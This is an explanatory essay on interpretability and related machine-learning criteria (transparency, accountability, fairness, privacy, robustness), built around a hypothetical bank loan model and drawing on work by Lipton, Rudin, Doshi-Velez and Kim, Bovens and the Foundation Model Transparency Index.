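# Interpretability and its neighbours in machine learning: transparency, accountability, fairness, robustness and privacy

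## What is asked of a machine-learning system besides accuracy?

Machine learning makes computer programs by fitting them to examples, whereas in older methods a programmer wrote out the rules. The resulting program is called a *model*, and the examples are its *training data*. Given a new case, the model returns a *prediction*, such as which digit someone has written by hand or how likely a patient is to return to hospital within a month. Developers judge a model first by its *accuracy*, which is how well its predictions match the true answers.

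People usually want a machine-learning system to be interpretable, transparent, accountable, fair, private and robust as well as accurate. A quality wanted in addition to accuracy on the system's task is an *auxiliary criterion*. Meeting one criterion does not guarantee meeting another, so a model that someone can understand may still be unfair, and a company that publishes its methods may still not answer for its mistakes. Writers blur these distinctions because the six terms so often appear together.

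### What a test score measures

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. It has records of past borrowers' income, debt and payment history, and of who repaid. It fits the model to these records and runs it on new applicants. The applicants come from two groups, A and B, which differ in some *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which decisions should not discriminate.

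To measure the model's accuracy, the bank keeps some records back, fits the model to the rest, and counts how often the model is right about the ones it kept back. If the bank tested the model on the records used to fit it, a model that had memorised them would get them all right. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of such tests, call testing on kept-back records the holdout method and set out the conditions under which its result can support a conclusion. The test records must have played no part in building the model, they must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them for the average error on the test to come close to the average error across that population. If these conditions hold, the score is a sound estimate of how the model would do, on average, on further cases from the same population.

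Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model is better than a trivial rule, or how its errors are distributed. Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past loans and the model gets 900 right. If 900 of the 1,000 borrowers repaid, a program that approved everybody would have scored as well. If 800 of the borrowers come from group A and 200 from group B, the same 90% accuracy could mean that the model is wrong about 10% of each group, or that it is wrong about half of group B and nobody in group A. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, raises the same concern about the scores that courts use to predict reoffending, since conventional measures such as accuracy give little assurance that the resulting decisions do not discriminate by race.

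The test records may also not come from the same population as future cases. The bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so its test records leave out the applicants it turned away and cover a narrower population than the one that will apply next year. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) mention a medical counterpart in their review of methods, *Interpretability and Explainability*. Where only surgery can confirm a diagnosis, the data may lack an accurate diagnosis for a large group of patients whose doctors chose a milder treatment.

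The population a model is used on can also change. Lipton notes that applicants can improve a credit score by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which changes their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. Sometimes using the model causes the change. Lipton cites work by Caruana and colleagues on predicting death from pneumonia, in which a model rated patients who also had asthma as being at lower risk. In the records they were at lower risk, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. More testing on the old records would not have revealed the problem, because the prediction was correct for those patients.

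Lipton argues that the common scores use only the predictions and the true outcomes, so they leave out whatever else matters about a decision. For example, an employer who hires with a model wants productive staff and also wants to act ethically and legally, but typically cannot make a model optimise ethics or legality directly.

### Six questions about the loan model

For the bank, the six criteria come down to questions like these:

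- Can the loan officer follow how the model gets from an applicant's income, debt and payment history to a refusal? (interpretability)
- Can people outside the bank learn which records the model came from, how the bank tested it and where the bank uses it? (transparency)
- When the model wrongly refuses someone, who has to answer for it, and to whom? (accountability)
- Does the bank refuse applicants from group B who would have repaid more often than it refuses such applicants from group A? (fairness)
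- Could someone who studies the finished model work out that a particular customer once missed payments? (privacy)
- Will the model still do well in a recession, or once applicants have learned which numbers to improve? (robustness)

The 90% figure isn't enough to answer any of these questions. Several of them can also be interpreted in more than one way. For instance, the fairness question above compares only applicants who would have repaid, but a critic of the bank might care more about how many loans each group gets in total.

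### The 2017 list

The phrase "auxiliary criteria" comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The paper is mainly about how to evaluate interpretability, which they define as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They also list the other things one may want from a system, with a short definition of each.

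Fairness, or unbiasedness, means that protected groups do not suffer discrimination. Privacy means that the method protects sensitive information in the data. Reliability and robustness both mean that the system reaches a certain level of performance even when its parameters or inputs vary. Causality means that when the model predicts a change in output after some intervention, the change would really happen. For example, if a bank's model gives a better score to an applicant who pays off a debt, that applicant should really have become more likely to repay. A usable method gives people information that helps them do a task; one example is a knob for adjusting the lighting in an image. A trusted system has the confidence of its users, as aircraft collision avoidance systems do.

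These working descriptions are too loose to test a loan model against, as Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge. Research communities had already produced *formal definitions* of fairness and privacy, which are exact enough for someone to prove or measure whether a system meets them. Doshi-Velez and Kim credit those definitions with a surge of rigorous work that did not need interpretability. Researchers still lacked formal definitions for many of the other criteria.

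The list omits transparency and accountability, though accountability has since become a regular entry in such lists. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, divides its subject into robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and accountability, and describes accountability as mechanisms for responsibility and oversight. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), on auditing software, uses a list that adds environmental well-being. It treats a system as accountable if a third party can assess it and assign responsibility when it fails.

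The meaning of "transparency" is less settled. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) covers transparency and interpretability in a single entry on how far humans can directly understand a model's structure and how it reaches predictions. Lipton also uses "transparency" to mean understanding the mechanism. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about the large general-purpose models they develop, and a company could earn points for a model whose workings nobody understands. It is clearer to use "interpretability" for the understanding of a mechanism and "transparency" for the availability of information about a system to the people who need it.

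### What each criterion is a property of

A model can gain or lose any of the six properties while every number in it stays the same. Ordinary grammar adds to the confusion, because "the model is fair", "the model is private" and "the model is interpretable" all seem to describe the model alone.

| Criterion | What it is a property of | What could change the answer for an identical loan model |
|---|---|---|
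| Interpretability | A model and a reader together | A customer reads it instead of a statistician |
| Transparency | A flow of information from the bank to others | The bank publishes its test results |
| Accountability | An institution and those it answers to | A regulator gains the power to fine the bank |
| Fairness | Decisions across people | Loan officers begin to overrule the model for some applicants |
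| Privacy | The procedure that trains the model or releases results | The same model comes out of a procedure with no protection built in |
| Robustness | A model together with a set of changes | The set grows to include a recession as well as typing errors |

The reader belongs in the first row because understanding depends on the person trying to understand. Marcinkevičs and Vogt report that machine-learning researchers have not agreed on a definition of interpretability, and that its meaning depends on the field of application and on who receives the explanation. They suspect that an all-purpose definition may be infeasible or unnecessary.

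The standard definition of accountability comes from outside computing. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), written about the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament or audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this definition, accountability applies to the bank rather than the loan model, because the bank is the party that owes an explanation.

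The fairness row is more contentious. Much technical work treats fairness as a feature of a model's inputs and outputs. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call this a category error. They argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that the tools inside those systems cannot be fair on their own. Their main example is a risk score that a judge sees before deciding whether to release a defendant. The developer may guarantee that, at given thresholds, racial disparity will stay below some percentage. If judges follow the score only some of the time, and depart from it more readily for some defendants than for others, the guarantee may no longer hold for the judges' decisions. The example does not show that measuring a model by itself is meaningless. At the bank, it is a good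 reason to count the loans that applicants were granted or denied as well as the model's recommendations.

The leading formal definition of privacy, *differential privacy*, limits how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) explains that the definition applies to a mechanism, a randomised procedure that takes in a dataset and outputs a result, and that in machine learning the result is usually the set of numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody can certify those numbers as differentially private without knowing how they were produced.

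Robustness has to be defined relative to a set of changes, because no model withstands every change. *Robustness and Trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) repeats a well-known example of an image model that had learned to treat grass as a sign of a cow. This shortcut works on pictures like those in the training data but fails on others, such as pictures of cows on beaches. Whether to call such a model robust depends on whether someone cares about that kind of change.

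Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, propose that four of the criteria each require a model's behaviour to stay stable when something changes. For fairness, the change is in the protected attribute while the model is in use. For robustness, it is in the environment, also during use, such as a move to a different hospital. Privacy applies to training, where adding or removing one person's record should leave the result nearly the same. Explainability is a mixed case, in which the model should ignore irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones in a predictable and meaningful way.

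The scheme helps with fairness, privacy and robustness because anyone using it must specify which change is at issue. It also makes conflicts easy to see. A model can become more accurate on existing data by using any pattern that helps, including patterns that another criterion requires it to ignore. The scheme fits explainability less well, because a model could respond to every change in an orderly way and still be too large for a loan officer to follow, and the formal part of the definition does not take the officer into account. Transparency and accountability are not among the four criteria, and it is hard to see how they could be, since no experiment on the model's inputs or training data would show whether the bank publishes anything or answers to anyone.

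For each criterion, it matters whether a formal definition exists and how much of the everyday idea it captures. According to the abstract of a conference tutorial, *Common Pitfalls for Studying the Human Side of Machine Learning*, computer scientists have proposed many definitions of fairness, accountability, transparency and interpretability, but none captures everything people mean by these words. Doshi-Velez and Kim think interpretability can help where formal definitions fall short, because a person who sees a system's reasoning can check it for faults that nobody managed to write down as a test. Experiments are needed to find out whether people actually notice such faults. For example, a loan officer who can follow every step of a refusal may not be able to tell from it how the bank treats a particular group of applicants.

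## What is interpretability, and can it be measured?

Understanding a model can mean several things, and people who call a model interpretable often don't say which they mean. Lipton distinguishes four of these meanings.

### Four kinds of understanding

Lipton divides transparency into three kinds. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's numbers and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation up to the prediction. It is *decomposable* if each input, number and calculation has its own meaning. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions, is decomposable when a branch stands for something like "diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* means understanding the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, one can prove that training will settle on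 a single solution. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of such sums.

A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied after training. It might be a sentence, a map of the pixels that most affected the output, or a similar case from the past. It can be useful without showing how the model works. Lipton notes that people explain their own decisions in this way, although nobody can follow the workings of a brain step by step.

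A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose the bank's loan model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, one for each word that might appear in an applicant's letter. Each weight has a meaning and the training procedure is well understood, but no loan officer could work through the sum. A small neural network with five inputs and three internal units has only 22 numbers, and a patient person with a calculator could follow it from start to finish. Lipton argues for this reason against calling linear models interpretable as a class. People may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time, but human capacity is so limited that a very large linear model, a long rule list or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact network.

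Lipton is also wary of reading too much into a single weight. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. A positive weight therefore does not show that vaccination causes flu.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The choice between a simple model and a complicated one with an explanation matters most when decisions can ruin lives. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use interpretable models for these decisions. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for any human to understect or that its owner keeps secret. The usual kind of explanation, which Rudin criticises, is a second model that imitates the black box. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary,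 so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong.

A model that imitates another model's outputs can still misrepresent how they were calculated. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. A defendant who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the first model used race.

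Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistyped 1% of them, more than half of the forms would contain an error. Rudin reports that a list of three rules is as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences.

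Many people accept black-box models because they expect interpretable ones to be less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data. The evidence for her claim is strongest for tables whose columns mean something, such as age or number of late payments. For images, sound and text, Rudin, Chen and colleagues accept in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that neural networks have the advantage, and they recommend networks with an interpretable structure built in.

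### Measures that leave people out

To build an interpretable model, a developer needs something to aim at during training. Rudin and colleagues write the goal as a sum to make as small as possible:

average error on the training data + C × interpretability penalty

The constant C sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a lower penalty. The penalty can be the number of inputs the model uses (its *sparsity*), the depth of a tree, or the number and length of the rules in a list. Rudin defends sparsity for tabular data on the grounds that people can hold only about seven things in mind, give or take two. But sparsity isn't the same as interpretability. Rudin and colleagues question whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable just because it used only a few pixels.

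These counts are proxies, and Doshi-Velez and Kim place them at the bottom of three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** real users do the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with the model's help, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. Explanations written by other people provide a baseline.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without expertise, do a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a new input, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
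- **Functionally-grounded:** nobody takes part. The researcher computes a formal proxy, such as sparsity, and shows that a new method scores better on it.

The proxy is the cheapest of the three, but it depends on the other two. If an algorithm cuts a tree from eight levels to four, someone still has to test whether loan officers understand the shorter tree better, using loan officers or at least people doing something similar. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend proxies mainly for kinds of model that human experiments have already validated.

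A method shown to be interpretable for one task may not be interpretable for another. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a table with a row for every real task and a column for every method. One cell would record how well decision trees less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Filling in the table would be expensive. A developer who cites "trees are interpretable" in effect assumes that most of the cells for trees would show similar results.

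### A scorecard and a tree

Suppose the bank is choosing between two small loan models. The first is a scorecard with five yes/no features:

| Feature | Points if yes |
|---|---|
| Steady income | 3 |
| No missed payments | 3 |
| Low debt | 2 |
| Account older than five years | 1 |
| Owns a home | 1 |

The bank approves anyone with six points or more. The second model is a decision tree of depth four. Each applicant answers four yes/no questions, and each answer determines the next question. A full tree of this depth contains 15 questions and 16 possible endings.

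The scorecard is smaller overall, with five point values and a threshold, but the tree takes less work to apply to one applicant, because the officer answers four questions and does no arithmetic. Lipton points out that simulatability can likewise refer to either the size of the whole model or the length of one calculation. Counting features doesn't resolve this ambiguity, since the tree might use 15 different features in total but no more than four for any one applicant.

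The count that matters depends on the task. An officer explaining one refusal may prefer the tree, while an auditor checking the whole lending policy would probably prefer the scorecard. The bank could give its officers both models and some new applications, then measure how often they correctly predict each model's output and how long they take. The resulting ranking would apply only to those officers and that task.

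### How hard is it to answer questions about a model?

Some theorists compare the interpretability of models without reference to people. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) measure how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's decisions. They consider one kind of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering it for the first kind falls into an easier class of computational problem.

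Take an applicant with a steady income and low debt who has missed payments, has a new account and rents. The scorecard gives five points, so the bank refuses. Here are three questions about the refusal:

1. *What is the smallest change that would reverse it?* One feature is enough. An older account would bring the score to six.
2. *What is the smallest set of facts that settles it, whatever the rest of the application says?* Three facts do: the missed payments, the new account and the lack of a home. Even with everything else in order, the applicant could reach only five points.
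3. *If the bank knows only about the missed payments, how many ways of filling in the other four answers lead to approval?* Three out of 16.

Each answer is exactly true of the scorecard. Rudin's objection that an explanation must be wrong somewhere applies only to imitations of a whole model. A statement about a single decision can be correct even if it leaves out most of the model.

Barceló and colleagues proved how quickly such questions get harder as the model grows. In the table, "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The linear models, like the scorecard, approve when a weighted sum passes a threshold.

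| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do some k inputs settle it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of inputs settle it? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| How many completions lead to approval? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but nobody knows a method for finding them that is fast in every case, and most researchers believe there is none. A coNP-complete problem is similar, except that counterexamples are easy to check instead of solutions. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly. #P-complete problems require counting solutions rather than finding one.

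Neural networks rank as the least interpretable, or tie for least, in every row, which fits the common opinion of them. Deeper networks also rank as less interpretable than shallow ones, at least for the first question and for a restricted type of network. For example, under a further assumption from complexity theory, networks with six layers are more interpretable than networks with 36.

Neither trees nor linear models do better overall. In a linear model each input contributes a fixed amount, so a program can find the smallest set of inputs that decides the result by sorting the inputs by contribution and taking the largest. This doesn't work on a tree, where an input may matter on one branch and never appear on another. Counting approvals is fast on a tree, because a program can add them up from the endings backwards, but on a linear model it amounts to counting the ways to fill a knapsack.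 Barceló and colleagues also show that this counting becomes fast when the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in an ordinary points scorecard. Such a scorecard is therefore fast to analyse on every task compared here, and by this standard it does better than a tree.

But this doesn't settle the bank's choice. The scorecard has only 32 possible applicants, and a computer could list them all instantly. The theorems describe what happens as models grow, whereas people can read only small ones. The linear model with 10,000 inputs also ranks well under these theorems, though no officer could follow it. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they note that their rankings depend on which questions are asked and on measuring the worst case.

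Later work has shown more clearly that a model's interpretability depends on the question asked about it. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) applies it to decision sets and decision lists, two other kinds of model built from readable rules. *ExplAIner* (2026) presents a formal language for such questions and a proof that some of them are very hard to answer even for decision trees. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast program could answer these, even with access to a solver for NP problems.

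*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the second question, so that a set of inputs need only preserve the decision with some chosen probability, and looks for a set from which no input can be dropped. Finding such a set for a single decision is NP-hard even on a decision tree, but finding one for the average over a fixed dataset is fast even on neural networks. This is because adding an input to the set never lowers the average probability, although it can lower the probability for a single case. A program can therefore remove inputs one at a time and put back any that turn out to be needed.

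Interpretability seems to be different from ease of computation. If they were the same, a large neural network would be interpretable as a whole but opaque case by case. That seems wrong, because a program can quickly find out which inputs a network relies on without anyone learning what the network does with them.

### Two routes to the same answer

Another group of definitions models the reader mathematically. An early example, *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021), treats the model and the reader as two systems that process information. For a given input, the model is interpretable by the reader if the reader can match each of the model's intermediate results to within a set tolerance. The relation isn't necessarily mutual, so a teacher may be able to follow a pupil's working even when the pupil can't follow the teacher's.

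Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a simpler condition, which they call *inference equivariance*. Their example is a model that looks at pictures of the figures 0 and 1. It receives two numbers about each picture and returns a third. The user has a translation for all three: the inputs mean "is it a one?" and "is it red?", and the output means "is it even?". For a picture of a zero that is not red, the test goes like this:

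1. Run the model and then translate. The inputs are (0, 0), the model returns 1, and 1 means "even".
2. Translate and then think. The inputs mean "not a one, not red". The user concludes that the figure is a zero, and that zero is even.
3. Compare the two answers. Here they agree.

If the two routes agree for every possible input, the model is interpretable to that user under that translation. If they agree for only some inputs, it is partly interpretable. A child who believes that zero isn't even would fail the test with the same model, so the definition makes interpretability relative to the user, as it should. A bad translation can also cause a failure, for instance one that turns both 0 and 1 into "yes, it's a one".

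The difficulty is checking every possible input. The scorecard requires 32 comparisons, which an officer could do in an afternoon. Black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels require 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which would take a computer checking a billion images a second about 40 trillion years. (*Foundations of Interpretable Models* states that this number exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is far smaller.) Testing a sample of inputs is feasible but gives no guarantee about the rest.

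Barbiero and colleagues prove that a shorter check is possible exactly when two conditions hold. A smaller set of *concepts*, such as "red" and "one", must contain all the information in the pixels that matters for the task, and the translation must preserve what each concept applies to. The user can then check combinations of concepts and ignore the pixels. This leaves less to check, but someone must also establish that the label "red", which a program assigns from the pixels, matches what the user means by "red".

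Another gap in the test is that a user could pass it by memorising a table of the model's outputs, without understanding anything about how the model works. In a follow-up, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) accept that being able to predict a model's output is necessary but not enough. They also require the model to belong to a class the user can reason about.

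### The Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turn these ideas into a procedure. It starts from a description of the reader, derives conditions that an interpretable model must meet, and turns each condition into a score for how badly a model breaks it. A developer can use the scores as penalties during training or design a model that meets the conditions automatically. The reader in their worked-out version has a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and a model is interpretable to this reader on three premises:

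- The model and the reader agree on what each concept means. If the reader judges one apple to be bigger than another, the model's "size" score must rise too.
- The output depends only on those concepts. Turning an apple upside down changes neither its size nor its roundness, so it must not change the prediction.
- The model combines the concepts in a way the reader can handle, for example by adding them up with weights.

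The scores can expose failures that a reader might miss. When three models that handle both images and text compared pictures by how red they were, none matched the true order, and two sometimes changed their answer when the pictures were swapped. Another test checked whether a language model's prediction depends only on the reasoning it writes out alongside its answer. A score of 0 means that it does, and 1 is the worst possible violation. Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8. Steerling-8B, a language model built around some 33,000 labelled concepts, needed about 500 of them to score below 0.1, which is still far too many for a person to inspect.

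The third premise shows how much depends on the description of the reader. One can test whether a model adds up its concepts linearly by raising and lowering a concept by the same amount and averaging the two outputs. The average equals the original output if the model is linear, but not if it squares the concept. A weighted sum of 500 concepts passes this test as easily as a sum of five, so excluding Lipton's oversized linear model requires a limit on the number of concepts, which the theory doesn't supply.

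*The Standard Interpretable Model* also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of design, but its experiments support a weaker conclusion. A small language model that had to predict each word from 623 concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) more than ten times as high as an ordinary one. Adding a second component that could use other information closed most of the gap. In the best version, the concept-based part could still run by itself, but it then predicted about as poorly as the concept-only model, so the extra accuracy came from the part that the reader can't follow in terms of concepts. This doesn't contradict Rudin's results on tables of meaningful data, but it suggests that they don't extend easily to language.

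### Can there be one definition?

Rudin writes that "there can never be a single definition" of interpretability, because what makes a model understandable differs between domains. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* quotes Murphy (2023), who similarly says that no universal mathematical definition exists or ever will. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) calls interpretability subjective and hard to quantify because it depends on who is reading.

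*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) takes the opposite side and identifies interpretability with the simplicity of a model's assumptions, regardless of its users' skills. It raises a good objection to definitions based on whether a user can predict the output, which is that they leave unclear whether the user may use tools. Most of modern science would be uninterpretable without instruments. One might add that every model would count as interpretable if the user had a powerful enough computer.

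A simple model can still be hard to follow, since a very short program can run for millions of steps. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, a review by the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), compares interpretability to the length of a model's shortest description, which is a property of the model, but also calls it a concept that users define.

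Recent formal work concedes less to Rudin and Murphy than it may seem to. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* states that its definition is not universal, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* lets the premises vary with the reader, much as different postulates give different geometries. But once the reader has been described, these theories determine what follows. Two researchers who accept the same premises can then disagree about whether a model meets them only if one of them has made a mistake, so a calculation can refute a claim that a model is interpretable.

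The description of the reader is still an assumption. Inference equivariance represents the user as a function that gives an answer for every input, with no lapses of attention. The experiments on redness used the known intensity of the colour as the standard, and in those on small language models a program had chosen the concepts, so neither shows that the premises describe a real reader. *The Standard Interpretable Model* leaves that question to user studies and maintains that the formal properties don't need any. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for something similar of proxies in 2017. Before the bank could apply the theory to its loan model, it would have to find out from its officers which terms they use, what they mean by them, and how many they can combine before they start making mistakes.

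## How do transparency and accountability differ from interpretability?

A loan officer can work through a model only if the bank has provided it. People outside the bank have often never seen the scorecard or its test results, and they may not know that a model played any part in a refusal. Someone who demands "transparency" may want this information, or may want to understand the model's mechanism, which is what Lipton means by the word. The two demands require different remedies, though a refused applicant may not notice the difference.

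### What happened, how and why

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they realise they are doing so. Explainability is a representation of the mechanisms that make the system work, and interpretability is the meaning of an output given the system's purpose. Transparency can answer the question "what happened", explainability "how" and interpretability "why".

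For the applicant who scored five points, what happened is that the bank ran five facts about her through its scorecard, got that total and refused her. How it happened is that steady income gave her three points and low debt gave her two, but the bank requires six. Why it happened is that the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and it treats missed payments as a sign that someone may not.

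NIST uses these terms differently from most technical writers. Doshi-Velez and Kim or Rudin would say that an officer who can follow the sum has an interpretable model, but in NIST's terms the officer knows "how" the decision was made, which is explainability. NIST's categories also overlap. It counts the model's structure as part of transparency, and it wants the information to suit the recipient's role and knowledge, so transparency also involves understanding. A separate question about what happened is still useful, because the bank can answer it by keeping good records, even if nobody can follow its model.

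NIST was still revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which contains this chapter, in August 2026, according to its website. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which appear in the definitions above.

### Open weights and a secret scorecard

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program that produces text one piece at a time. Its developer has published its *weights*, the roughly 671 billion numbers that training produced. Anyone with enough hardware can download the model, run it, alter it and record every multiplication it performs. Even with all this information, researchers can explain only fragments of what such models do, and nobody can follow a whole answer from input to output.

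Now suppose the bank uses a ten-line scorecard that its officers understand completely, but keeps it in a safe, so applicants know nothing about it.

Rudin would call both of these models black boxes. For some purposes that is reasonable, since an applicant can't check either one. But the bank could end the secrecy by posting its scorecard online, whereas DeepSeek has already published its model's weights and the model is still hard to follow.

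A simple rule is also harder to keep secret. Ten yes/no lines allow only 1,024 kinds of applicant, so a consumer group that learned the decision for each kind would know exactly what the rule does without seeing it. In practice, the bank would notice a thousand odd applications. A language model can take any text as input, so there is no comparable list of its outputs.

### Counting disclosures

Availability of information is the easier of the two meanings to measure, because one can list the facts an outsider might need and check which are public. Several standard documents are based on this idea. A *model card*, proposed by Mitchell and colleagues in 2019, records what a model is for, how its developer tested it and how well it performs on different groups of people. A *datasheet*, proposed by Gebru and colleagues in 2018, records where a dataset came from and how it was collected.

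The most thorough measure of transparency is Stanford CRFM's index, which scores companies that develop large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each worth one point (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Thirty-four indicators concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about the effects.

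The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports about themselves, and the team compiled reports on six more from public documents, which an AI agent helped find. Two people independently scored each of the 13 companies on 100 indicators. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond to their draft scores, and this raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

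The mean score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about what went into their models, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data. This also weakens the companies' accuracy figures, because outsiders can't tell whether the test data was new to the models.

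The mean had been 58 in 2024, but much of the fall may come from changes in the method. The team kept only nine indicators exactly as they were between the two editions and changed the set of companies. Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, for example, OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it did not, and seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points.

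The results also show that publishing a model's weights is not the same as being transparent. The five developers that published the weights of their main model scored higher on average than the eight that did not. But Stanford CRFM reports scores of only 32 for DeepSeek and 26 for Alibaba, which both published their weights, while Writer came second without publishing its own. Open weights are only one of the 100 indicators. An outsider who downloads a model learns little about where the data came from, what the company paid the people who labelled it, or who uses the model.

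Some researchers think one point is far too few. In October 2023 the open-source research group EleutherAI published a critique of the index's first edition by people connected with BLOOM-Z, an openly released model that they thought the index had scored too low. They argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They complained that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48%, although researchers would have given it zero, and that open weights and open data together were worth three points in 100. They compared some indicators to praising a gun company for handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries, and predicted that companies would hire staff to write whatever the checklist asked for.

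The 2025 edition addresses part of this criticism. A company used to get a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. An evaluation must come with published code and prompts to count as reproducible. The complaint about effort is still partly valid. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not, partly because they could reveal things the team could never have found. Small differences between companies probably mean little, since the paper gives two scores each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31).

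Counting disclosures also doesn't measure whether a company's practices are good. A company earns a point for disclosing the pay, location and legal protection of workers who produce training data, however low the pay. It can also earn a point by stating that it lacks some piece of information and naming the firm that has it. That seems right for an index of transparency, since an admission of ignorance is informative, but it means a high score shows only that a company has told people a lot. The scorers worked from documents, so the score doesn't establish that the documents are true or that anyone has acted on them.

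### Answering to someone

Accountability involves acting on the information. Bovens warns that people often use "transparency" as a synonym for accountability, and he rejects this usage because publishing information does not necessarily lead any particular body to examine it. If the bank posts its test results online and nobody with authority reads them, the bank has not been held accountable.

Accountability in Bovens's sense needs a forum, such as a court or a regulator, to which the bank must justify its conduct. The forum can question whether the bank's information is adequate and whether its conduct was legitimate. The bank's obligation to take part can be informal.

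Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some would stop at reporting and debate. Bovens includes them because otherwise a company could give an account and carry on as before. The consequences only have to be possible. They don't have to be legal penalties, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints, often can't punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting people compensation. For this reason Bovens avoids the word "sanctions".

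Accountability and public transparency can therefore each exist without the other. Suppose an ombudsman calls in the bank's credit director, reads the secret scorecard, asks why home ownership earns a point, and obtains a loan for someone the bank wrongly refused. The bank has accounted for its conduct even if the public never sees the scorecard. A bank that publishes everything but operates in a country without a regulator or a working court is transparent but unaccountable. Asking customers for their opinions before launching the model may be a good idea, but it wouldn't count as accountability either. Bovens treats accountability as happening after the fact, and in a consultation nobody has to justify anything or face a judgement.

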